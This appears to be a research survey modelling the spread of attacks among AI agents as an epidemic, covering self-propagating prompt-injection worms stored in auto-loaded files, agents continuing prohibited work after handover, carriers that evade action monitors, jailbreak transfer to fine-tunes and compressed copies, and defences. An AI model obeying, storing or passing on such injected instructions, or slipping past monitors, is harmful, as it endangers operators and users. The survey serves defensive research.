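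Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the agent that the researchers had infected could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the first infected agent.

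To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and exchange messages, then erased the conversation so that the agents kept only their files. Infected agents then met new clean ones, for up to ten hops. For attacks that made agents carry out a specific action, the success rate stayed nearly constant after a small drop at the second hop.

Agents were much more likely to spread the material if they stored it in a file that their software loads automatically at every start. This happened in 88% of infections, and these agents infected their next partner 55% of the time. In the other 12%, the material went into an ordinary file, and the rate was 17%. Most of the failures in this second group happened because the agent never passed the material on. In SEIR terms, two agents with the same infection can therefore have very different infection rates, and an investigator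 who finds the material in an agent's files cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is spreading it.

Ideologies often changed as they spread. Some chains kept infecting new agents without slowing while the original message faded or became milder. Tracers who look for the original wording, or even the original idea, could miss later cases in the same chain.

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, has the most trials. It tested five models in OpenClaw with three routes of infection and three harmful actions, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the second agent stored the attack, carried out its harmful action after a restart and then passed the attack on. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-on packages of the kind that agents install from a public marketplace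 succeeded most often (82%), followed by direct messages (55%) and web pages (51%).

These rates are per encounter, and each encounter allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. First attempts alone succeeded between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. Calculating R0 from the 63% therefore requires multiplying it by the number of encounters an agent has, since using the number of messages it sends would give a far too high result.

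The study also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Each hop succeeded 96% of the time through add-on packages, 86% through web pages and 74% through direct messages. Packages and pages carry identical copies, but agents rewrite the messages they pass on, which gradually weakens them. The experiments used Minimax-M2.5 by default, the most compliant of the five models, so chains through the others would probably be shorter.

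A model's susceptibility also varies with its setting. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy ideology in the coding team, but in the pairwise chains it was about as susceptible to action-based attacks as Claude Haiku 4.5. An adapted version of the attack in *AgentWorm* succeeded 57% of the time in a second agent framework, compared with 91% for the corresponding route in OpenClaw, although both used the same model. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents without a task were infected more often than busy ones, and that a short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all infections. A laboratory value therefore describes a model in one setting, just as the R0 of a disease varies from place to place.

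### Adoption after exposure

In these experiments an attacker tries to make agents pass something on. Wu and colleagues ask a different question: if one agent drifts into prohibited behaviour, will another agent that takes over its work continue it? Their R0 is the number of contacts during the infectious period, λ/γ, times the chance of adoption, p:

```
R0 = (λ/γ)·p
```

where a compromised session passes material to others at rate λ and stops being compromised at rate γ. A session with two contacts an hour that stays compromised for three hours has six, so R0 exceeds 1 if the chance of adoption is above one in six. For populations of mixed models, the paper uses a next-generation matrix.

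The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark measures something close to p. It has 20 scenarios, each with an isolated service in which an agent can complete a legitimate task or commit a prohibited action. The agent receives the legitimate task in the normal condition and a harmful request in the direct condition. In the exposure condition, it takes over unfinished work from another agent that was about to commit the prohibited action. A protected log records what the agent does, so producing harmful text alone does not count.

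Under the main protocol, four models caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases after exposure. Exposure also led to harm more often than a direct request for the same action. The rate of harm rose from 40% with a direct request to 85% after exposure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 20% to 55% for GLM-5.3. An agent's refusal of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether it would resist an outbreak.

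Partial exposure had much less effect. When Wu and colleagues cut the unfinished work short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm at any of three cut-off points. A smaller GLM model caused harm in 6 of 60 cases, and in all six the fragment still ended with a complete action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved, not because it resisted. In an epidemic model, such an agent would still be exposed rather than recovered.

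Wu and colleagues state that these figures are not an R0. They did not measure how often agents start to misbehave without prompting, and 20 normal tasks are far too few to estimate this rate. Even if none of the 20 causes harm, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% at the 95% confidence level. Each test covered one handover, so they did not observe an outbreak over several steps. The unsafe work came from a modified model rather than a natural failure, and an agent that commits a prohibited action does not necessarily pass it on.

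### How many contacts start an outbreak

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, use a simpler calculation, a branching process, to decide when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. If an agent's messages reach k others and each becomes infected with probability p, the agent causes kp new cases on average. The threshold is at

```
k·p = 1
```

An outbreak can start in a channel with ten readers if the attack's success rate is above 10%. From published success rates, Wang and Saxena conclude that such a channel would let an outbreak start even if all ten readers ran the most resistant leading model in LivePI, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in what they read. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts, which must exceed 1/p, where p is the success rate.

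At the 40% success rate measured with Kimi-K2.5 in *AgentWorm*, an infected agent has to meet more than 2.5 new agents for the attack to spread. In the pairwise chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, carriers after the first infected about half of their partners, averaged over the two types of file, so more than two meetings would be enough. An infected assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the attacker's goal into roughly 40% of its documents, and readers of such a document adopted the goal 69% of the time. Each reader of an average document therefore had about a 28% chance of adopting it, which puts the threshold between three and four readers.

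Above the threshold, chance can still end an outbreak early. If contacts respond independently, the probability x that an outbreak dies out is the smallest solution of

```
x = (1 − p + p·x)^k
```

With k = 10 and p = 0.2, each case causes two new ones on average, and an outbreak takes off 84% of the time. But agents that run the same model and read the same message may well respond in the same way. In the extreme case, where either all ten are infected or none are, the average is still two, but the outbreak takes off only 17% of the time. An outbreak that does take off grows from one case to eleven in a single step. Correlated responses make outbreaks rarer but more sudden, which leaves less time for tracing.

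Wang and Saxena provide some evidence of such correlation. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In their own tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sold its whole position after a fake headline every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 77% of the time. A simulated market of 400 such agents crashed in every run. The crash was a common-source event because every agent read the same headline, but agents on one messaging channel could react just as uniformly to a message from a compromised agent.

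The number of contacts is much less certain than the success rate. *AgentWorm* assumes five peers per agent, and the pairwise chains brought agents together automatically. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put agents on a simulated social network, where an attack had to compete with unrelated posts, their usual method produced no attack that spread. They also identified several attempts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but found no evidence that any spread very successfully. A high success rate in a private conversation is therefore weak evidence of a high R0 on a busy public channel.

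### Time, recovery and silent carriers

Agents in these experiments rarely recovered unaided. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that almost all of 1,473 infected assistants still held the attack in memory 15 time steps later, the longest interval it checked. In *AgentWorm*, the attack survived five restarts in all 90 trials. If carriers never recover and keep meeting new agents, kp eventually exceeds 1 for any success rate above zero. R0 then depends on how many different agents a carrier meets before somebody intervenes, and whether it keeps passing the attack to them.

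The second limit can be substantial. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed infected agents that failed to pass the material on because they were still doing leftover work. Such an agent is infected but hardly infectious, and the SEIR model has no state for it. The agent could start spreading the attack again when it finishes that work.

Spread can also pause without ending. In one of the 30-assistant runs, the chain of infections that began with one contaminated document added no cases for 23 steps, more than twice the usual interval between infections, and then five more assistants became infected. Epidemiologists often declare an outbreak over after a set period without new cases. For attacks that persist in files, that period would have to depend on how long people keep opening old documents.

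Few measurements are in real time. The ten-step interval between infections comes from the simulation's schedule and cannot be converted to minutes. *AgentWorm* includes one trace with clock times. An agent received the attack by direct message, stored it 25 seconds later and passed it on 90 seconds after that, when a newcomer joined the channel. To prevent every onward infection, a notice would have had to arrive within those 90 seconds. The delay depended on when the newcomer joined, so on a quiet channel the latent period could have lasted days.

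Some agents also spread the attack without doing anything else harmful. With Kimi-K2.5, this happened in at least 7% of trials. The attack spread in 55% of trials but carried out its harmful action in only 48%, because the model sometimes blocked the action without removing the attack. A monitor that watches for harmful actions would miss these agents, which lowers the alarm share q.

### Measured and unmeasured parameters

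The table compares the parameters in the epidemic formulas with what the experiments measured. The chance of infection at a single contact is the best measured, but most of the parameters that determine whether tracing works have not been measured.

| Parameter | Measured so far | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection per contact (p) | 40–84% per encounter in OpenClaw, by model (*AgentWorm*); 17% or 55% per meeting, by type of file (Papadopoulos and colleagues); 69–100% per contaminated document read (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Rates on busy public channels or among mixed models in real use |
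| Harm after exposure to unsafe work | 40–95% for four models (Wu and colleagues) | How often those agents pass the behaviour on |
| Contacts per case (k) | None in real use; researchers assumed or scheduled them | Contacts between deployed agents |
| R0 | Early R of 1.3–2.1 among 30 simulated assistants (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Any value for a real population |
| Variation between cases | 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Variation in larger networks |
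| Latent period (1/ε) | 90 seconds in a single trace (*AgentWorm*) | Its average and spread |
| Time between successive infections | Median of ten simulated steps (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | The same interval in minutes or days |
| Removal rate (γ) | Almost no unaided recovery over 15 steps or five restarts (*Share-Borne AI Virus*, *AgentWorm*) | How quickly operators find and clean real cases |
| Rate of spontaneous first cases | Harm in 0–5% of 20 normal tasks, too few for an estimate (Wu and colleagues) | The natural rate |
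| Coverage (α), alarm share (q) and timely share (s) | None; some carriers spread the attack without its harmful action (*AgentWorm*) | All three, for any population of agents |

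## Laboratory tests of detection, tracing and isolation

A defence can slow the spread of an attack between agents by lowering the chance that an agent adopts it, limiting how many others each agent reaches, removing the attack sooner, or finding a larger share of cases. Researchers have mostly tested these methods one at a time, and some have also measured false alarms or lost usefulness.

### Warnings and vaccines

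In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to make AI agents less likely to adopt malicious instructions. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent a malicious instruction to one of them. The attack succeeded if an agent then ordered the laboratory's robot to carry out a dangerous reaction.

The experiments compared two kinds of defence. Safety instructions told the agents to be wary of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only refused, and an active version, in which they also warned others. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models from 2024.

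| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Unusual but harmless requests that agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 13% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 12% | 61% |
| Passive vaccines | 17% | 88% |
| Active vaccines | 10% | 88% |

Only the instructions made agents less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of the harmless requests without a defence and 17% with active instructions. Active vaccines and instructions protected about equally well, given the margins of error, so the main reason to prefer vaccines is that they did not measurably reduce cooperation. Results also varied by model. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more often with safety instructions (28% or 33%) than without a defence (14%).

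Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to follow odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Their measure of security also does not count agents that carry the attack without causing the final harm. An epidemic model needs the share of agents that misbehave. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a study of another safeguard for groups of agents, reports this share separately from whether the group as a whole resists.

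### Spreading a cure through the network

When agents have many contacts, operators have to remove the attack quickly after agents adopt it. With five peers per agent, the threshold formula in *AgentWorm* implies that operators would have to clean 67% to 81% of compromised agents in each interaction cycle, depending on which AI model the agents run.

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a cure that spreads from agent to agent. They tested it in the *Agent Smith* simulation, where the manipulated image spreads because agents choose it over the other images in their albums. A few agents run the defence. When one of them receives the manipulated image, a language model detects that the agent's answers have become harmful, and the agent creates a harmless "cure" image that other agents will choose over the manipulated one. The cure spreads through ordinary chats, displacing the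 attack in infected agents and protecting clean ones for as long as it stays in their albums.

The attack eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the attack converts cured ones. This condition does not limit how many agents catch the attack before then, and in the experiments most did. With 4 of 128 agents running Cowpox, 84–92% had caught the attack by round 32, compared with 94–100% without it. By round 50, 0–3% were still infected, compared with 94–99% without Cowpox.

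The delay occurs because a Cowpox agent has to be infected before it can make a cure. If agents are infected at random, the first of four Cowpox agents to be infected will be about the 26th case on average. With 16 Cowpox agents, it will be about the eighth. In the experiments, raising the number to 16 reduced the peak share of infected agents to about 40%.

The detector was fairly weak. In a single check it classified 84.7% of outputs correctly, with 2.8% false positives and 12.5% false negatives. The three figures add up to 100%, so the error figures must be shares of all outputs. If half of the outputs were harmful, the detector missed a quarter of the harmful ones. Cowpox can tolerate this because its agents usually encounter the attack several times.

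Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtained the cure and adapted the attack to overcome it. The second wave peaked much lower than the first. They note that, as a side effect of the cure, agents keep returning to the same image and their conversations become monotonous.

### Predicting behaviour to catch infection early

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) proposed a defence called Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), which tests every agent before it talks to others. The paper models each agent as benign, infected or cured. Without a defence, agents are only benign or infected, and the infected share follows the *Agent Smith* equation in discrete steps, where β is again the chance of infection and γ is the chance of recovery per round.

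The cured state describes agents that hold a cure like Cowpox's. With x and y standing for any two states, the share of agents that move from x to y in a round is

```
½·T(y|x)·p_x·p_y
```

where p_x and p_y are the shares in each state and T(y|x) is the chance that a meeting converts an agent from x to y. A contagious cure wins by moving nearly everyone into the cured state, where agents keep choosing the same image. FLP instead returns infected agents to the benign state. The formula above fits FLP badly, because it makes recovery depend on meeting a benign agent, whereas under FLP each agent cleans itself. The *Agent Smith* equation is a better description, with a much larger γ.

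The defence works in four steps:

1. Before each round, the agent plays four invented characters in two pairs and holds a practice conversation for each pair. Nothing leaves the agent.
2. The defence checks whether the characters behave too much alike. A healthy agent's characters tend to choose different images, while an infected agent's keep choosing the manipulated one. The measure is the entropy −Σ P·log P, where P is the share of choices that each image receives. With two pairs, it is 0 if both choose the same image and 0.69 if they choose different ones. Healthy characters sometimes coincide by chance, so the defence flags an agent only if the conversations are also unusually similar in meaning.
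3. For a flagged agent, it compares the practice conversations with those from the previous round. A sharp change suggests a recent infection, and little change suggests an older one.
4. For a recent infection, it deletes the newest image and chat record. For an older one, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected. When a suspicious group has three images or fewer, it deletes the group.

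In eight attack settings with 128 agents, at most seven agents (5.5%) ever showed the infection, compared with 100% without a defence. The seven include up to four that the researchers had infected at the start. In most settings, FLP cleaned those four before the first chat, and the infection did not spread.

The threshold explains why it works so well. If the defence cleans a carrier with probability r before each round, the carrier takes part in (1 − r)/r further rounds on average, and it can pass on the image in half of them. The reproduction number is then

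```
R = β·(1−r)/(2·r)
```

Even if every exposure led to infection, cleaning just over a third of carriers before each round would keep R below 1. In separate tests, FLP detected at least 88% of infected agents and removed 98% of manipulated images. Together, these rates give an R of about 0.08. This assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch a carrier, and R would be higher if FLP kept missing the same ones.

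The detection test used 800 agents and had a false-alarm rate of 6–7%. The paper gives the infected share as 70%, but its figures are consistent only with 30%. False alarms matter more when infection is rare. With four carriers among 128 agents, a 6.7% rate produces about eight false alarms per round and at most four real ones. If one agent in a thousand were infected, about 99% of alarms would be false. This is tolerable in FLP because an agent usually loses only a few images to a false alarm, but it would not be tolerable for an operator who disconnected every flagged agent.

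| | Cowpox | FLP |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that run the defence | 4 of 128 | All |
| When it acts | After one of those agents catches the attack | Before each round of chats |
| Agents that ever caught the attack | 84–92% by round 32 | 0–5.5% over 64 rounds |
| Peak share infected | 55–78% | 0–3% |
| Variety of images chosen, relative to a healthy system | 41–60% (rerun by Ma and colleagues) | 100% with the main model |
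| Main cost | Repetitive conversations | Twice the running time; loss of about a fifth of harmless images in a cleaning test |

When Ma and colleagues reran Cowpox on four models, 95–100% of agents were infected at some point. Their evidence for FLP is less consistent across models than the table suggests. With InternVL2, image variety under FLP fell to 54% of normal by the end, though it fell further under Cowpox. The published infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade FLP, because an attack that spreads reliably makes agents behave alike, but they report no test of an attack adapted to evade it. Both defences were built for manipulated images, and neither paper tests them on attacks that spread through text.

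The two defences suit different operators. FLP protects only the agents that run it, so an outbreak can continue among the rest unless the share α of agents running it exceeds 1 − 1/R0. Cowpox can clean agents that the defender does not control, but it does so by changing their memory, and their owners may object. None of the thresholds for hidden deployments account for this kind of cleaning.

### Isolation by design

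Designers can also limit an agent's contacts in advance by restricting its network access, giving it a separate workspace, or preventing it from writing to files that persist. There is much less test evidence for these measures. In a container experiment by Tencent's Wu and colleagues, which involved no AI model, restricting network access broke the chain where separate workspaces alone had failed.

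The evidence for blocking writes to files that load at every start is indirect. In the pairwise chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the infection rate was 17% in ordinary files. If blocking those writes moved every infection into ordinary files, a carrier would need about six meetings to sustain the spread instead of two. The agents that used ordinary files may already have been less receptive, so a direct test could find a smaller effect.

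Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calculates the combined effect of such measures for an invented population with two classes of agents. On average, each case causes fewer than one new case in its own class, but infections between the classes raise the overall reproduction number to 1.092. Isolation and limits on persistence, both enforced from outside the agents, reduce it to 0.381. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured.

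Matsuoka also warns that isolation can fail during recovery. If agents can alter their own backups, restoring a backup may bring the attack back. Backups therefore need credentials that the agents do not hold.

Fewer connections do not always make a system safer. *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a blog post about experiments with six models, compares roles, memory designs and connection patterns. The connection pattern that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another. The experiments measured whether agents carried out harmful requests, not whether an attack spread, but they suggest that designers should test a connection pattern in the setting where they will use it.

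### Tracing influence inside agent systems

A message log shows that an agent received a document, but not whether the document affected what the agent did next. Without that information, tracers have to suspect every recipient. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, calls the missing record execution provenance, a graph of what an agent reads, writes and does, with links showing how each item led to others. The survey separates influence from support, and tracing an infection requires the links for influence, since a false memory can cause an action without being good evidence for it.

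The survey finds that no benchmark in its catalogue tests a complete chain of provenance, and that few systems protect their records from tampering, which is a particular concern when compromised agents help write those records. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) has each agent report the origin of the values it uses but does not rely on those reports alone. It also learns what an agent's normal runs look like and checks each action before it happens. It blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks hidden in retrieved content and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. Because it checks only actions, it would miss an exploit that travels in the text of an agent's reply.

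NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, introduce, reconstructs influence from the logs after a run. Simpler methods fail for three reasons:

- Agents paraphrase. An agent may summarise a web page and then write a report from the summary, so a search for copied text finds nothing.
- Agents reuse old material. A note saved on Monday may shape a report on Thursday, after the tracking for Monday's session has ended.
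- An input can change what an agent decides to do without any of its content appearing in the result.

NeuroTaint handles delayed reuse by storing each item in memory with its origin. To detect paraphrase, it compares the meaning of inputs and outputs as well as their wording. If that finds no link, it removes or alters the suspect input and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

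The main test had 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence. The table compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks for a path from an untrusted input to a sensitive action.

| Evidence needed to find the link | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | FIDES found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 100% | 75% |
| Several scattered fragments | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Similar meaning, including delayed reuse | 85 | 88% | 47% |
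| Effect on a decision | 40 | 93% | 43% |

Overall, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the links and raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios. FIDES found 54% and raised false alarms in 106, so it performed about as well as guessing.

Missed links at this rate would do little harm to tracing. If each missed link counts as a notice that never arrives, the closed-form threshold at R0 = 2 rises from 81% coverage to 82%, or to 84% with the 88% rate for paraphrase and delayed reuse. Recording the connections of more agents would therefore help more than improving the detector.

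False alarms are a bigger problem for tracing over several steps, because each one can cause others if the system traces the contacts of every agent it flags. At the benchmark's rate of 8%, chains of false alarms would grow without end once agents had more than 12 contacts each. The rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless scenarios were designed to look suspicious. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases as a second check, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real links.

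These results are for agents running GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only 55% of the scenarios labelled as real influence. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models stopping some attacks before any action occurs, but the test does not separate those cases from links that NeuroTaint missed. The analysis takes about a quarter of a second per recorded unit of execution, which would be fast enough for the 90-second infection trace in *AgentWorm*, but NeuroTaint starts only after the run ends.

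### Retraining a safeguard from a few examples

Instead of finding each case, developers of hosted models can retrain the classifier that screens requests, which protects every deployment behind it at once. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how many examples of a new jailbreak this retraining needs. They gave each defence one successful example from each of six types of jailbreak and used a language model to generate up to 1,000 variants of each example for training.

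The best method retrained the classifier on these variants. It reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and of unseen modified versions by 93.6%, while blocking only slightly more harmless requests than before. Without the generated variants, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Filters based on text patterns worked well against the original types but much less well against modified versions.

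The experiment tested requests to individual models, not attacks passing between agents. If the 93.6% reduction also applied to those attacks, it would bring any R0 below about 15 under the threshold. "Rapid" refers to the number of examples, not elapsed time, and the experiment assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues name timely detection and timely updates as conditions for success but measure neither. They add that a fast response is not enough if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

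Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best performance against unfamiliar jailbreaks after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small classifier in commercial use through six rounds of training. A new round starts whenever its developers' system confirms a new kind of jailbreak or harmful content. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates itself from published research and collections of jailbreaks on a schedule the user sets, such as weekly or monthly.

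A weekly schedule adds an average wait of three and a half days to the time it takes someone to publish the jailbreak. That may be adequate for a technique that people share on forums, but it is far too slow for an exploit that agents pass on within minutes, unless the operator can isolate the affected agents until the update is ready.

### Coverage and turnaround together

The threshold formulas require both the share of deployments visible to the defence and its response time, but none of these experiments measures the two together.

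| Experiment | Coverage | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| Cowpox | 1 to 16 of 128 agents | Depends on when a Cowpox agent happens to catch the attack |
| FLP (Ma and colleagues) | All agents | Before the next round |
| NeuroTaint (Cai and colleagues) | Complete logs for every run | A quarter of a second per recorded unit, after the run |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Every action of the agents tested | Before the action |
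| *Rapid Response* | Every request to the protected model | Not measured |
| *AdaptiveGuard* | Every request to the protected model | 2–38 update steps |

Cowpox comes closest, because adding more Cowpox agents increased coverage and produced a cure sooner. But the experiments did not vary the delay separately, so the results cannot show how much greater coverage and the earlier cure each contributed.

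The experiments also leave out contact tracing. FLP tests every agent whether or not it has met a carrier, and NeuroTaint finds links without notifying anyone. Active vaccines make agents warn one another, but the warnings aren't aimed specifically at agents that a known case has contacted.

A direct test could use the same 128-agent simulation. Researchers would hide a chosen share of agents from the log, delay each notice by a chosen number of rounds, and count how many others each carrier infects. Because these agents can pass on the attack in their next chat, the closed-form model predicts that tracing one step at a time would fail at any R0 of 2 or more, even if the log covered every agent.

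## Tests and surveys of fine-tunes and copies

In the simulations, researchers could list every agent and knew which model each one ran, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such list. When someone finds a jailbreak for the model, the developer needs to know which fine-tunes and compressed versions share the weakness, and how many of them anyone can find.

### Whether a parent's jailbreak works on its fine-tunes

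In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They used each original model to prepare jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, then tried them on its fine-tuned versions, which the imagined attacker could not query or inspect.

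The success rate depended on the attack. A standard automated method worked on 22% of requests on average when the researchers prepared it on the parent, and on 50% when they prepared it on the fine-tune itself. A method they designed to survive fine-tuning worked on 76%, ranging from 63% for the Llama 2 13B family to 89% for the DeepSeek 7B family. The old "Do Anything Now" prompt, which makes no use of the parent, worked on 0–9%. The rates for attacks prepared on the parent count only jailbreaks that succeeded on both models, as a share of all requests, so the share of jailbreaks that worked on the parent and carried over to the fine-tune is at least as high.

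A fine-tune's purpose made little difference. Among the fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, the strongest method succeeded 66–78% of the time, and the mathematics model was no safer (69%) than the general ones (66% and 69%). The table shows the same method's results when the fine-tune differed from its parent in other ways as well.

| Type of fine-tune | Average success over eight families | Range |
|---|---|---|
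| Ordinary fine-tune | 75% | 62–83% |
| Fine-tune made with a small add-on (an adapter) | 77% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tune with further training on human preferences | 67% | 54–76% |
| Fine-tune compressed to 8 bits | 76% | 62–86% |
| Fine-tune compressed to 4 bits | 74% | 57–82% |
| Fine-tune with a hidden mark in its output (a watermark) | 76% | 64–85% |

Only training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful, lowered the rate noticeably, and the jailbreaks still worked about nine tenths as often. Because this training usually follows an ordinary fine-tune, it is also the closest the experiment comes to testing a second generation. How much of a weakness survives five or ten generations is unknown. The comparison also leaves out merges, which combine the weights of several models.

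These fine-tunes came from one laboratory and a few standard datasets, so the rates may differ for the models that people publish. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) offers a small check by measuring attacks that insert hostile text into the input of a released model, Laya, and two of its fine-tunes. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Laya, 22% on a multilingual fine-tune and 31% on a second fine-tune. Attacks that worked on Laya tended to work on the second fine-tune too. Retraining the second fine-tune from a different random starting point changed its rate by less than two percentage points, so chance in training does not explain the drop from 56%.

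A developer can use the parent model to predict which jailbreaks will also work on its fine-tunes. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the parent's internal activity. For the Llama 2 7B family, it predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a given jailbreak would work on a fine-tune not included in its training data. That is accurate enough to decide which models to test first, but not to declare any of them safe.

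### Compressed versions

Compression, or quantisation, stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A compressed copy is similar to its parent model, and jailbreaks that work on the parent work about as well on the copy, as the table shows. Compression can also weaken safeguards that worked in the parent.

The size of this effect varies. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful prompts safely at full precision and 81% after one common type of compression, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Gemma 7B stayed at 92–94% under four methods, while a fifth made nearly all of its answers unusable. *Jagged Robustness* (2026), however, finds that 4-bit compression made models more deceptive and more willing to fulfil unsafe requests, and weakened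 some safeguards more than others. A developer who tests only the original model could miss weaknesses found only in compressed copies.

Compression can instead weaken a compromise planted in the weights themselves. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports on two models whose altered weights made them obey harmful requests about 85% of the time. Compressing them to 8 bits barely changed that rate, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 40% for one and 62% for the other. A quick test may therefore miss the compromise in some 4-bit copies of a sabotaged model, although the copies in this experiment were still far from safe.

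### Relatives without a recorded link

Developers often release a model in several sizes. In Laufer and colleagues' family trees, each size is a separate base model because Hugging Face records no parent for it. Different sizes can still share weaknesses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Researchers prepared the attacks on the smallest of four Qwen3 models, where the attacks succeeded 48–61% of the time. The same attacks, unchanged, succeeded 22–36% of the time on the three larger Qwen3 models and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

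Models with weaker safeguards are also vulnerable to attacks prepared on unrelated models. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) used 20 open-weight models to prepare attacks and tried them all on Mistral 7B. Attacks from related models succeeded 30–45% of the time, and attacks from unrelated models 23–47%. On Llama 3 8B, attacks from any one source model succeeded no more than 5% of the time. The strength of the target's safeguards mattered more here than its relation to the source model. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually worked best on fine-tunes of the model used to prepare them, but often succeeded more than 60% of the time on fine-tunes of other models.

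Similar internal workings may explain both patterns. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and measured, for every pair of models, how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. A prompt's strength was always a good predictor when the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a low similarity score does not show that a model is safe.

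Angell and colleagues also made models more similar through distillation, training one model to imitate another's harmless answers. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. Distillation can therefore help jailbreaks transfer between models that share no weights or recorded ancestry.

For a recall, the family tree is a good guide to which models to test first, but it cannot rule out models outside it.

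### Whether repairs pass down

Repairing a parent model does not change its existing fine-tunes, so each owner has to either repair their fine-tune directly or replace it with one made from the repaired parent.

Direct repair can take little data and computing time. Wertheizer and colleagues trained a small protective add-on from 30 harmful requests and a larger set of ordinary ones, in 15 to 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. It cut the success rate of attacks prepared on other models from 36% to about 1% on Mistral 7B, and to about 1% or less on four more models. The developer could publish the method and let owners run it, although it needs some tuning for each model.

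The repair is weaker against attackers who have the repaired weights, which anyone can get if the owner publishes them. When Wertheizer and colleagues prepared attacks on the repaired models, success fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but one method still worked on Llama 3 8B 42% of the time, compared with 50% before the repair. *Snare* (2026) describes another protective add-on. Attacks prepared on the base model mostly failed on the protected version, but their success rate did not fall consistently for Qwen 2.5 7B or Vicuna 13B.

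Owners can also add examples of attacks or refusals to the training data. For the Laya fine-tune in *Antares-Smaug*, adding examples of the attacks cut their success rate from 31% to 3%. Refusal examples were much less effective against Tan and colleagues' strongest method, cutting its average success rate over four families from 75% to 65%.

Tan and colleagues propose a different defence, in which the owner secretly rearranges the parent's weights before fine-tuning. This reduced the average to 25%. The rearranged parent gives the same answers as the original, so a jailbreak for one works on the other, and all of the protection must come from how the later fine-tuning proceeds. Because the weights have to be rearranged before fine-tuning, the defence can't help models that have already been fine-tuned.

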